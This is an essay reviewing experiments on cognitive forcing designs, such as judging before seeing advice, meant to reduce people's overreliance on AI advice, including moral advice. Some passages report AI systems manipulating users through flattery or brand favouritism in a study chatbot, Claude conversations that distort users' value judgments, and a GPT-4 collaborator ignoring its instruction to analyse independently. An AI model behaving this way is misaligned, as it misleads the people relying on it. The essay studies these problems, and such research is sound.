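When advice is available only on demand, people may never look at it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) describes a later task in which participants chose exercises for fictional people and could click a button to see the AI's advice. Participants who scored low on need for cognition opened the advice 21% of the time, and those who scored high opened it 52% of the time. If people clicked as rarely in 2021, part of the fall in overreliance came from people not reading the advice. Buçinca,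 Swaroop and colleagues also found no relation between how much people overrelied on the AI and how much they learned about the task. They now doubt the idea behind the original designs, that a lack of mental engagement is the only cause of overreliance.

Any interruption might have had much the same effect. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, suggests treating the effect of forcing as a baseline for how much people improve simply by paying attention. Researchers can then test whether a more specific design adds anything. By that standard, a judge-first design has to do better than a plain delay before its benefit can be credited to the recorded judgment. Comparing judge-first with advice-first does not test this. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* made that comparison with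 trainee teachers and again found the benefit mainly where the AI was wrong.

### Limits of the study

Buçinca and colleagues say a key limitation of their study is that it used a single low-stakes task. They have some confidence that the results will generalise, because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts. This suggests that experts can overrely on AI too, but it is weaker evidence that the same designs would help them. A doctor who is made to pause has more knowledge to draw on than a layperson looking at a plate of food, and may also have less time.

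The participants were US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the top performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus, so most had little financial reason to study the explanations. People with more at stake might check the AI's suggestions without being forced, which would leave less for forcing to improve. However, excluding the 49 least careful participants made the sample more careful. A real product would keep such users, and they may be the most likely to type anything to get past a prompt.

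The AI's errors were also all easy to check, because it missed something participants could see for themselves and displayed the list that revealed the mistake. Some bad moral advice can be checked in the same way. A chatbot might recommend selling the laptop to a stranger for $300 and miss the fact, stated in the question, that the uncle has already paid a deposit. A seller who stopped to think could notice the omission. Other moral advice is bad because it gives too little weight to a promise, and checking the facts can't settle how much weight the promise deserves.

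The break-even calculation has the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which of 100 recommendations about promises are wrong before counting the errors.

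## Later experiments on questions with right answers

Since 2021, researchers have tested cognitive forcing designs on X-rays, criminal cases, medical diagnoses and documents drafted by AI. Some of the designs reduced overreliance, and others made no clear difference. Judging first also sometimes led people to use good advice less. No task required people to judge what a person ought to do, though one concerned a defendant's guilt and another concerned a psychiatric patient's risk of violence.

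### Judging first or seeing the advice first

Experiments on the order of judgment and AI advice predate 2021. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants who gave estimates both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, call the gain marginal and mention a similar experiment that found no difference between the orders. In another 2019 study that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer program's prediction and could then change their own. They changed it in only a minority of cases, perhaps because they knew the program was right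 only 68% of the time.

Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists each examine 40 X-rays of dogs and look for 33 possible findings in each one. An AI gave a confidence percentage for every finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven of the radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after they had recorded their own diagnoses. A finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 specialists who had examined the X-ray earlier had reported it.

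When the AI flagged a finding, the advice-first group reported it 71% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. To isolate the influence of the red triangle, the researchers compared findings just below and just above the 60% line, where the AI's confidence was nearly the same. The advice-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. The judge-first group reported 25% and 40%. Some of that smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, because the judge-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. Those 70 were about 5% of the judgments on which they disagreed with the AI.

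Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The best evidence comes from findings on which specialists usually agree, because their right answers are the most trustworthy. When the AI was wrong about these, judge-first radiologists were right 66% of the time and advice-first radiologists 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The gain is twice the loss, but the AI was right on about 94% of all findings. At that rate, judging first would prevent about 2 errors in every 1,000 findings and cause about 19. Overall accuracy was 90% in the judge-first group and 91% in the advice-first group, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

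The order mattered little for critical findings, which call for immediate care. Of the critical findings that the AI flagged, the advice-first group reported 67% and the judge-first group 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into critical diagnoses anyway. They also found that when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Commitment to a recorded answer seems a likelier explanation for this than closer reading of the advice.

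In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave better initial judgments, but their final judgments were no better. In the first experiment, 150 participants from Spain read seven witness statements in each of three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They judged only how strongly the evidence pointed to guilt, not how bad the act was or what punishment it deserved. All the statements in a case pointed towards the same verdict. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and its assessment contradicted the statements in the last one.

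Advice-first participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave their own verdict with the assessment no longer on the screen. Judge-first participants took the same two steps in the opposite order. The table shows what participants did in the case where the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right verdict without the AI's assessment on the screen | 66% | 37% |
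| Ended with the right verdict after confirming or changing the AI's | 43% | 34% |
| Ended with "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| Ended with the AI's verdict | 14% | 20% |

Two thirds of the judge-first group gave the right verdict before seeing any advice. After they saw the AI's wrong assessment, only 43% did, which was not significantly more than in the advice-first group. Few of them adopted the AI's verdict, and many ended on "medium" instead, so the wrong advice seems mainly to have made people less sure.

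The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. Judge-first participants again started closer to the evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence, for example, they rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. But this advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's assessments, and 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the advice-first group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

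These results may understate what judging first can do. Participants gave their final verdict by pressing a button to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so the judge-first group ended by correcting the AI's answer instead of reconsidering their own. A judge-first chatbot could ask users whether they want to change their own first answer. There was also little overreliance to reduce, since only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment. People may defer far more at work. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

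Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should probably judge first and use the AI for a second opinion, but that a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, should settle any disagreement between the person and the AI. A person with a private dilemma has no auditor or committee, but a friend might be able to fill that role.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors who judged first were much more willing to revise their answers than doctors who saw the AI's advice first. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases, based on real patients, with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up as a collaborator. In the advice-first group, 27 doctors saw the chatbot's analysis before giving their own. In the judge-first group, 43 doctors wrote down their diagnoses and next steps using ordinary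 reference works, then pasted them into the chatbot. The chatbot gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised each diagnosis.

The judge-first doctors scored 75% before they used the chatbot and 82% afterwards. The advice-first doctors scored 85%, and the chatbot alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the advice-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. The judge-first doctors' scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the chatbot and fell in 12. The trial provides little evidence about overreliance, because the researchers did not plant errors in the advice.

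The judge-first doctors may also have received less independent advice. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In the cases they sampled, the chatbot listed all three of a doctor's diagnoses among its own 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it analysed the same cases without them. A designer could avoid this problem by generating the advice before the chatbot receives the user's judgment.

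The breadth of the advice may also have helped the advice-first group. The chatbot offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, while the doctors had to give only three of each. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, predicts that early advice narrows people's thinking most when it comes with an explanation supporting one answer. A list of five diagnoses could instead have broadened the doctors' thinking by suggesting possibilities they would have missed.

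*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared judging first with using the AI from the start, and diagnostic accuracy rose substantially with both. However, the doctors who judged first were five junior specialists and those who used the AI from the start were residents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the order from that of training.

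### Partial explanations and questions about a draft

Other designs make people work with the advice instead of judging before they see it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave gaps in the AI's reasoning for users to fill. In one task, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network of points. In the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both tasks, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

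Partial explanations, which left a gap meant to make people think, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In the food experiment, by contrast, forcing worked better than explanations alone. The difference may lie in how easily people could check the answer. A path through a network is usually easier to check than to find. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

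Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite two more encouraging results on active engagement. In one experiment, an AI that framed its assessments as questions helped people judge whether an argument was logical, and helped more than an AI that gave explanations. In another, people learned from an AI's recommendations only when they actively considered them.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on longer texts. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready each draft was, answered their group's questions about the plan, rated the draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted a faulty draft as overreliance.

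People who had to identify the plan's assumptions overrelied least, and people who had to imagine a change to a key step overrelied most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so neither differed significantly from the 60 participants who just clicked "Proceed". People who answered both sets of questions did no better than those asked only about assumptions. The participants who just clicked "Proceed" also had some prompt to reflect, because they rated every draft twice.

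Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for differences among participants and tasks, and its results make the comparison with no forcing harder to interpret. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who identified assumptions as for the no-forcing group. But the model also ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw figures, and it shows tasks with errors as easier, whereas the raw figures show them as harder. Both reversals would make sense if the model had actually predicted inaccurate feedback. In that case, questions about assumptions did better than no forcing; otherwise, they did worse. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study can't establish that either kind of question is better than none.

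When the drafts contained no error, the group that identified assumptions rejected them least often and the no-forcing group most often, although the differences were not significant. Judging first appeared to make people more resistant to correct AI advice in the X-ray study, but these questions showed no sign of doing so.

When people write with an AI, they can keep a right answer and add a wrong one to it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to complete eight tasks each. Participants wrote customer-support answers based on a company document, with text suggested by a language model. Some suggestions contained hallucinations, or statements the document did not support. The researchers built three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First, to make people examine the suggestions.

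Forcing improved the overall quality of the answers, but it did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answers, even when the two conflicted. For instance, an employee might read in one answer that the company pays for home internet and, a sentence later, that it does not. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers, so anyone who keeps the right one rejects the wrong one. Here people could include both, so Ashktorab and colleagues could not measure overreliance simply by checking whether people agreed with the AI.

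### Biased and manipulative advice

Forcing has also failed to protect people from a biased AI. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 participants, who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, none of the three designs reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced, and the failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

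Biased recommendations may be especially hard to catch with cognitive forcing. In the food experiment, participants could see the rice that the AI had missed. But a person who thinks carefully about a single patient may find nothing wrong with a recommendation, because the bias shows only across many patients. People may also share the AI's prejudice. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants followed an algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. If they had judged first, their own judgments might well have shown the same bias, and the algorithm's agreement would then have seemed to confirm them.

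Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without an AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, the decisions stayed unbiased. The experiment did not test forcing, and nobody has compared the two remedies directly. Still, it suggests that a designer worried about bias could start by having the AI describe the case without recommending a decision.

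Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 participants plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some of its recommendations were plainly worse, such as a lower-rated hotel at a higher price. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn the user. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% when warned at the moment of manipulation, a significant reduction.

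The researchers also tested a version in which users had to write a response to each warning. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the groups with no warning or a warning alone. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't establish that writing made the warnings less effective, but it also gives no reason to think that writing helped. Two more groups learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, one with forcing and one without, and neither did significantly better than the group with no warning.

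### Why the results differ

The AI's error rate explains part of the pattern, as the break-even calculation suggests. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals in the 2021 experiment but only about 6% of the findings in the dogs' X-rays. Frequent errors are not enough to make judging first helpful, though. The AI was wrong in a third of the criminal cases, and judging first still did not improve the final verdicts.

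People also need a first judgment that is good enough to keep. In the first guilt experiment, most participants reached the right verdict on their own in the cases the AI got wrong, so they would have done better to keep it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors scored 75% alone and the chatbot scored 87%, so on average the doctors gained by moving towards its answers. The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so the gap may have widened.

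The form of the advice may matter as much as its timing. Fogliato and colleagues gave their radiologists a triangle and a percentage, and those who judged first seldom changed their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues gave their doctors a commentary on every diagnosis, including the doctor's own. Fourteen of the doctors who judged first asked the chatbot no further questions, yet all fourteen changed something in their answers. The two tasks differ in many other ways, and amending one part of a long answer is easier than reversing a yes or no. But the contrast fits the reasons-based explanation of egocentric discounting, and people who get moral advice with reasons may also be more willing to change their answers than the radiologists were.

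The number of decisions could matter too. Each radiologist made 1,320 judgments, while participants in the first guilt experiment considered three cases. A prompt that makes people think at first may become a formality after many repetitions. *Who Does What?* cites work that connects forcing with "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can stop paying attention to alerts they see often. None of these experiments tested this by varying the number of decisions. Someone deciding whether to sell a laptop to an uncle makes only one decision, so fatigue is less of a concern, but that person also has no series of cases from which to learn when to trust the chatbot.

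The effects of forcing vary more consistently between people than between tasks. In the 2021 experiment, forcing helped people high in need for cognition more reliably than people low in it. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in the trait also gained more from the AI's explanations. In the violence-risk study, forcing failed particularly among people low in the trait. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on advertising, health messages and web use in which people high in need for cognition looked for more information and processed it more deeply. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to people who are not inclined to examine advice on their own.

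## What forcing costs users

A forcing design takes time and effort from every user, including those who would have used the advice well anyway. Buçinca and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2021 paper that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Ghosh and colleagues call this trade-off a central challenge for designers. But the average ratings support the trade-off much less clearly than the abstract suggests. The experiments in this section also concerned food, health, loans and office writing, not moral advice.

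### Average ratings in the food experiment

After each block of questions, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Explanations only | Forcing | Difference between explanations and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | Not significant |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | Not significant |
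| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | Not significant |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Significant |

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between forcing and explanations. An interface with an extra step is more complex, so rating it that way doesn't necessarily mean disliking it. Participants did not find the task harder with forcing, and they preferred forcing to having no AI.

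Trust may still have fallen a little, since the paper's statistics are compatible with a true drop of zero to about 0.4 points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly on any rating, so the experiment gives no evidence that users mind judging first more than waiting or clicking a button.

### What the correlations can show

The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted it less or liked the system less tended to do better. Those who found the task harder were also better at spotting the right ingredient.

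These correlations come from comparing people, so they could arise even if everyone used the same design. Suppose two people see the AI's suggestion with an explanation. One notices that the AI has missed the rice, corrects it and gives the AI 2 out of 5 for trust. The other notices nothing and gives it 4. The more accurate person reports less trust, but the interface did not cause the difference. The low rating is also a reasonable response to an AI that makes mistakes, so it would be odd to count it as a drawback.

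Participants who liked the system more also did worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right. If liking the system had simply made people follow it, they would have done better on those questions. Perhaps some participants were both less careful and more generous with their ratings. People low in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking less, partly fit this description. They found the right ingredient 44% of the time, compared with 67% for the others, and their preference ratings were slightly but not significantly higher.

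Each participant used two designs, so the researchers could have run a better test by checking whether each person preferred the design with which they made more mistakes. The paper reports no such check.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which Buçinca also worked on, found only weak links between people's ratings and their results. People who enjoyed the task more overrelied on the AI slightly more, but the correlation was 0.1, or about 1% of the variation. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, overrelied more but were also more accurate overall. This would make sense if they followed both its good and its bad advice and most of it was good. How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt or how demanding they found the task.

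Research on teaching gives a cleaner example of people preferring what helps them less. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which students preferred passive instruction and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active instruction. The study compared the two methods directly, though it was about learning rather than using advice.

### Workload, helpfulness and time

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-written plans, forcing did not significantly increase people's overall workload. Participants rated their mental load, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance after each of the five writing tasks. The average of these ratings hardly depended on whether they had answered questions about the plan or just clicked "Proceed", and depended much more on the task.

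People who answered questions about both the plan's assumptions and a change to a key step found them more mentally demanding than people who answered only the questions about assumptions. They also rated their questions more helpful than either of the other groups rated theirs, although they did not overrely significantly less. Contrary to the trade-off, people gave the most demanding version the best rating. The paper's abstract also reports that users found the questions about a changed step more helpful than those about assumptions, but that difference was not significant.

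Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried both kinds of question and a version with no questions. Six preferred the questions about assumptions, four preferred those about a changed step, and one preferred no questions. Ten wanted some kind of forcing in their everyday AI tools. One of the other two had praised the assumptions questions for giving structure to the review, so people can value a prompt in a study without wanting it every day. The interviewees may also have spoken more favorably about the prompts because they were talking to a researcher who had paid them to try them.

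In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) found less favourable reactions. Their 108 participants planned meals for people with diabetes. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of support. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can only show how people reacted to further demands. One group had to state their own confidence and estimate the AI's. This group found the system less easy to use and less useful, and trusted it less, than people who received a written explanation.

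A group that had to consider questions from the AI also gave low ratings, but this result is less certain because the paper's text and one of its tables assign the same figures to different designs. Each group had only 18 people. If the contrast with the writing experiment is real, it may be because questions about a plan, unlike a request for a confidence rating, show people where to look for a mistake.

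Neither the food experiment nor the writing experiment lists time among its outcome measures. The added time is easiest to calculate for the wait design. Participants in the food experiment spent about 15 minutes on 26 questions, or 35 seconds each, even counting the questionnaires. A 30-second wait is nearly as long as they spent on the average question. The wait would matter little to someone choosing one laptop, but a clinician who reads 100 scans a day would lose 50 minutes.

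Those 50 minutes might bring little benefit, since forcing did not improve overall accuracy in the food experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where a model predicts that they will substantially improve the decision. A system that imposed the wait on 10 scans out of 100 would take only five minutes of the clinician's time, but it would have to identify the 10 scans where waiting would help most.

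### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already did well. They split participants at the median score on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. An asterisk in the table marks a significant difference between explanations and forcing within a group.

| Result | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
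|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: got both choices right | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| AI wrong: followed it on the ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| All questions: got both choices right | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Preference, out of 5 | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. The rise from 3% to 6% in the other group was not significant. A significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and the published margins of error suggest that the gap between the 9-point and 3-point gains could easily be chance.

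Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The groups differed more only when participants also had to pick the best substitute. Perhaps forcing made both groups notice the AI's mistake, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking went on to find a good replacement.

With explanations only, people low in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong ingredient less often than people high in it, but not because they were more discerning. 38% of their answers were wrong in some other way, compared with 16% in the high group.

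The ratings in this table are the paper's best support for the claim that people dislike what helps them. People high in need for cognition gained more from forcing, but they also trusted it less, liked it less and found it more complex than explanations. Ratings from people low in need for cognition hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this second group might therefore accept, and benefit from, stricter designs. They did not test a stricter design, so this remains a guess.

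Later research makes it less clear that need for cognition matters. In Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications with various kinds of AI help, and those high and low in the trait did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and the trait did not change how explanations affected overreliance when the mazes were hard. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think about how they were using a language model. The feedback's effect on how often they handed their answers over to the model did not vary significantly with need for cognition, trust in AI or confidence.

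None of these three tested the forcing designs from the food experiment. Cau and Spano suspected that differences appear mainly when an interface leaves work to the user, and they describe two studies of music recommendations that fit this idea. In the first, users had to open the explanations, which affected the confidence of people high and low in the trait differently. A follow-up with always-visible explanations found no such effect. If they are right, a strict judge-first step might affect people more equally than an on-demand button, which people low in the trait may be less likely to click, but no study has compared the two designs in this way.

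### Evasion and habituation

Users who must give their own judgment before seeing the chatbot's answer can give an insincere one. They can type "not sure" or put the slider anywhere just to get to the answer. The experiments provide only a little evidence of how often people do this.

The best evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues' logs. Participants had to answer a question about the assumptions behind at least one step of the AI's plan, but on average they answered questions about several steps. Those who had to choose the most critical step tended to pick one that was central to the task. Participants were engaging with the questions, but they were earning £12.50 an hour, plus a possible bonus for good feedback, and most chatbot users have no such incentive.

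The food experiment excluded 49 people for careless answers, but the paper doesn't report which designs they had used. If forcing made more people give up and click on anything, excluding them would have hidden part of its burden on users.

Researchers could detect throwaway answers by comparing first judgments with the answers of people who have no AI. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment on criminal cases, two thirds of the judge-first group reached the right verdict before seeing the AI's wrong one, so most of them had evidently tried. Researchers have no score to compare on a moral question, but they could vary a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the uncle has already paid a deposit. If first answers stayed the same, people probably gave them little thought.

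A careless first answer might do harm. Falk and Zimmermann found that people who wrote down an estimate then neglected information that challenged it. A seller who types "take the $300" just to get past the prompt could likewise end up defending that answer. This is conjecture, since nobody has tested whether people feel committed to an answer they gave without thinking.

People will probably get used to forcing and stop thinking when they see it, but this is also conjecture. Participants in the food experiment answered only 13 questions with each design, and those in the writing experiment finished five tasks in about an hour. A test would have to follow the same users for weeks and check whether their first answers become shorter, quicker or less accurate.

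Users may also leave. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist systems with forcing and adopt them less, but their participants could not take the question elsewhere without losing their pay. A chatbot user can open another app within seconds. In the food experiment, forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. If a forcing design did the same for users who stayed, but a quarter of users moved to a chatbot without it and kept following wrong advice 64% of the time, average overreliance would be 52%, and a quarter of the benefit would be lost. The loss would be greater if the users who left were those whom forcing would have helped most. This is possible because, in the food experiment, only the group high in need for cognition liked forcing significantly less.

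### Ratings of real conversations

People also rate chatbots in everyday use, including in conversations about moral questions. In their January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which a user might repeatedly ask Claude whether they are a good person.

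Across all topics, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. In Sharma and colleagues' larger sample, nearly all the users who handed over value judgments had explicitly asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they seldom pushed back against the answer. A company that replaced such verdicts with "What do you think?" might well see its ratings fall.

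The study can't show that ratings would fall, because it did not compare these replies with others that asked users for their own judgment. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the tone but not the verdict. Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings may not be typical, and are more likely to rate especially good or bad conversations.

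Ratings were much lower when a conversation contained signs that harm to the user's value judgments or actions had already happened. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. The ratings also don't measure how many other users felt regret and never told the chatbot. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, ratings were still above average, presumably because most of these users still held the beliefs.

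Companies also use people's preferences to train chatbots, so a dislike of forcing could affect how future models behave. Sharma and colleagues examined this with a preference model, a program trained to score replies for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, then used the preference model to select from up to 32 replies to each. This did not much change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment. Such training would therefore do little to teach a chatbot to ask users what they think, though it might not remove the habit either.

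Users who rate advice immediately also don't yet know how their decision will turn out. A seller who hears that it is fine to take the $300 may press thumbs up that evening and speak to the uncle only the next day. The uncle doesn't get to rate the conversation. Researchers could ask sellers to rate the advice again a month later, both those who had to judge first and those who didn't, and see whether either group's ratings had changed. But later ratings are biased too, because a seller whose uncle happened to take the news well will probably think better of the advice than one whose uncle didn't.

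## Experiments in which people make a moral judgment before advice

Only a handful of experiments have had people make a moral judgment before seeing advice. They suggest that an AI can still change people's minds after they have committed to an answer. Most had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is much harder to tell whether the AI sways people less often when they judge first.

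### Measuring influence without a right answer

Researchers can measure how much advice changes people's answers about the laptop, even though they can't score those answers as right or wrong. They randomly assign each seller to read advice to take the $300 or advice to keep the promise, then compare the two groups, which should otherwise be similar because the assignment is random. If 60% of sellers take the $300 after reading advice to take it, and 40% do so after reading advice to keep the promise, the advice has an influence of 20 percentage points.

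A judge-first design protects people's independence if it shrinks that gap, for example to 55% against 45%. The gap could shrink because people tell good advice from bad or because they resist advice in general, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that their judgments are better.

Some experiments instead report how often people follow the advice. In the first example, sellers follow it 60% of the time. Sellers who never looked at the advice would still match it 50% of the time, provided the chatbot recommends each option equally often. The influence is therefore twice the distance from 50%. A following rate of 55% means an influence of only 10 points, not that most people were persuaded.

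In judge-first experiments, researchers usually report how many people switch. The influence of the advice is the share who switch after advice against their first choice, minus the share who switch after advice that supports it. If 15% switch after opposing advice and 5% after supporting advice, the influence is 10 percentage points. Some people switch even after the chatbot endorses their answer because they have second thoughts, misread options or click carelessly.

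For the same reason, a judge-first experiment needs a group that answers twice without any advice, to measure how many people change their minds anyway. If 8% of that group switch, then opposing advice caused 7 percentage points of the 15% switching rate, and supporting advice prevented 3 points of switching.

### A robot's advice before or after a first opinion

In two online studies from 2020, participants read a moral scenario, and some received a robot's advice immediately. Others first gave their own opinion, then received the advice and could adjust their decision. The researchers expected the advice-first participants to rely more on the robot and feel less certain of their decisions, but found this pattern only in the more complex of two scenarios.

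Perhaps people form a view of a simple case while they read it, so asking for their opinion before giving advice adds little. A complex case may leave them undecided, and immediate advice can then determine their judgment. If so, judging first would make the most difference in the cases people find hardest. But the studies used only one scenario at each level of complexity, and the two may have differed in other ways. Finding an effect in only one scenario also doesn't establish that the effects differ.

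The judge-first participants were more certain, perhaps because they had thought the case through or because they were committed to the answer they had recorded.

People may also resist moral advice from a robot more than moral advice from a chatbot. In *A Robot’s Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated*, Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix (2024) had 317 people make non-moral, somewhat moral or very moral decisions with a recommendation from a robot. Participants were less receptive to the recommendation in moral situations, whether the robot spoke in a social or a functional way. If people already discount a robot's moral advice, the advice has less influence for a judge-first design to remove. In the experiments that follow, by contrast, advice labelled as AI-written influenced people about as much as advice labelled as human.

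### Switching after a first moral choice

The clearest figures on switching come from a doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), which reports four experiments on moral advice. In the last one, 356 people recruited through the University of Regensburg made their judgments before reading advice. They considered two everyday dilemmas, one involving a neighbour and one a homeless man, and two sacrificial ones, including the footbridge version of the trolley problem. For each dilemma, they chose one of two options, read two sentences of advice that either supported or opposed their choice, and then marked on a slider which option they would choose now. A mark on the other side of the midpoint from their first choice counted as a switch.

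The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or a previous participant, whose portrait was shown with it, but the text was the same either way. When the advice opposed their first choice, people switched in 13.1% of cases if it was attributed to ChatGPT and in 16.7% if it was attributed to the previous participant. The difference was not significant.

| First choice | Opposing advice | Switched after AI label | Switched after human label |
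|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Be generous | 24.5% (13 of 53) | 34.6% (18 of 52) |
| Generous | Be selfish | 10.9% (10 of 92) | 10.5% (10 of 95) |
| Harm one to save several | Do not harm | 16.7% (6 of 36) | 23.4% (11 of 47) |
| Do not harm | Harm one to save several | 7.5% (7 of 94) | 10.0% (10 of 100) |
| All | | 13.1% (36 of 275) | 16.7% (49 of 294) |

People switched more often after advice to be generous than after advice to be selfish. Wolff suggests that generous advice acts as a social corrective, giving people an acceptable way to return to a norm they had departed from. That may be right, but the two rows cover different groups of people. Only people who had first chosen selfishly could receive opposing advice to be generous, and they may have been less sure of their answer from the start.

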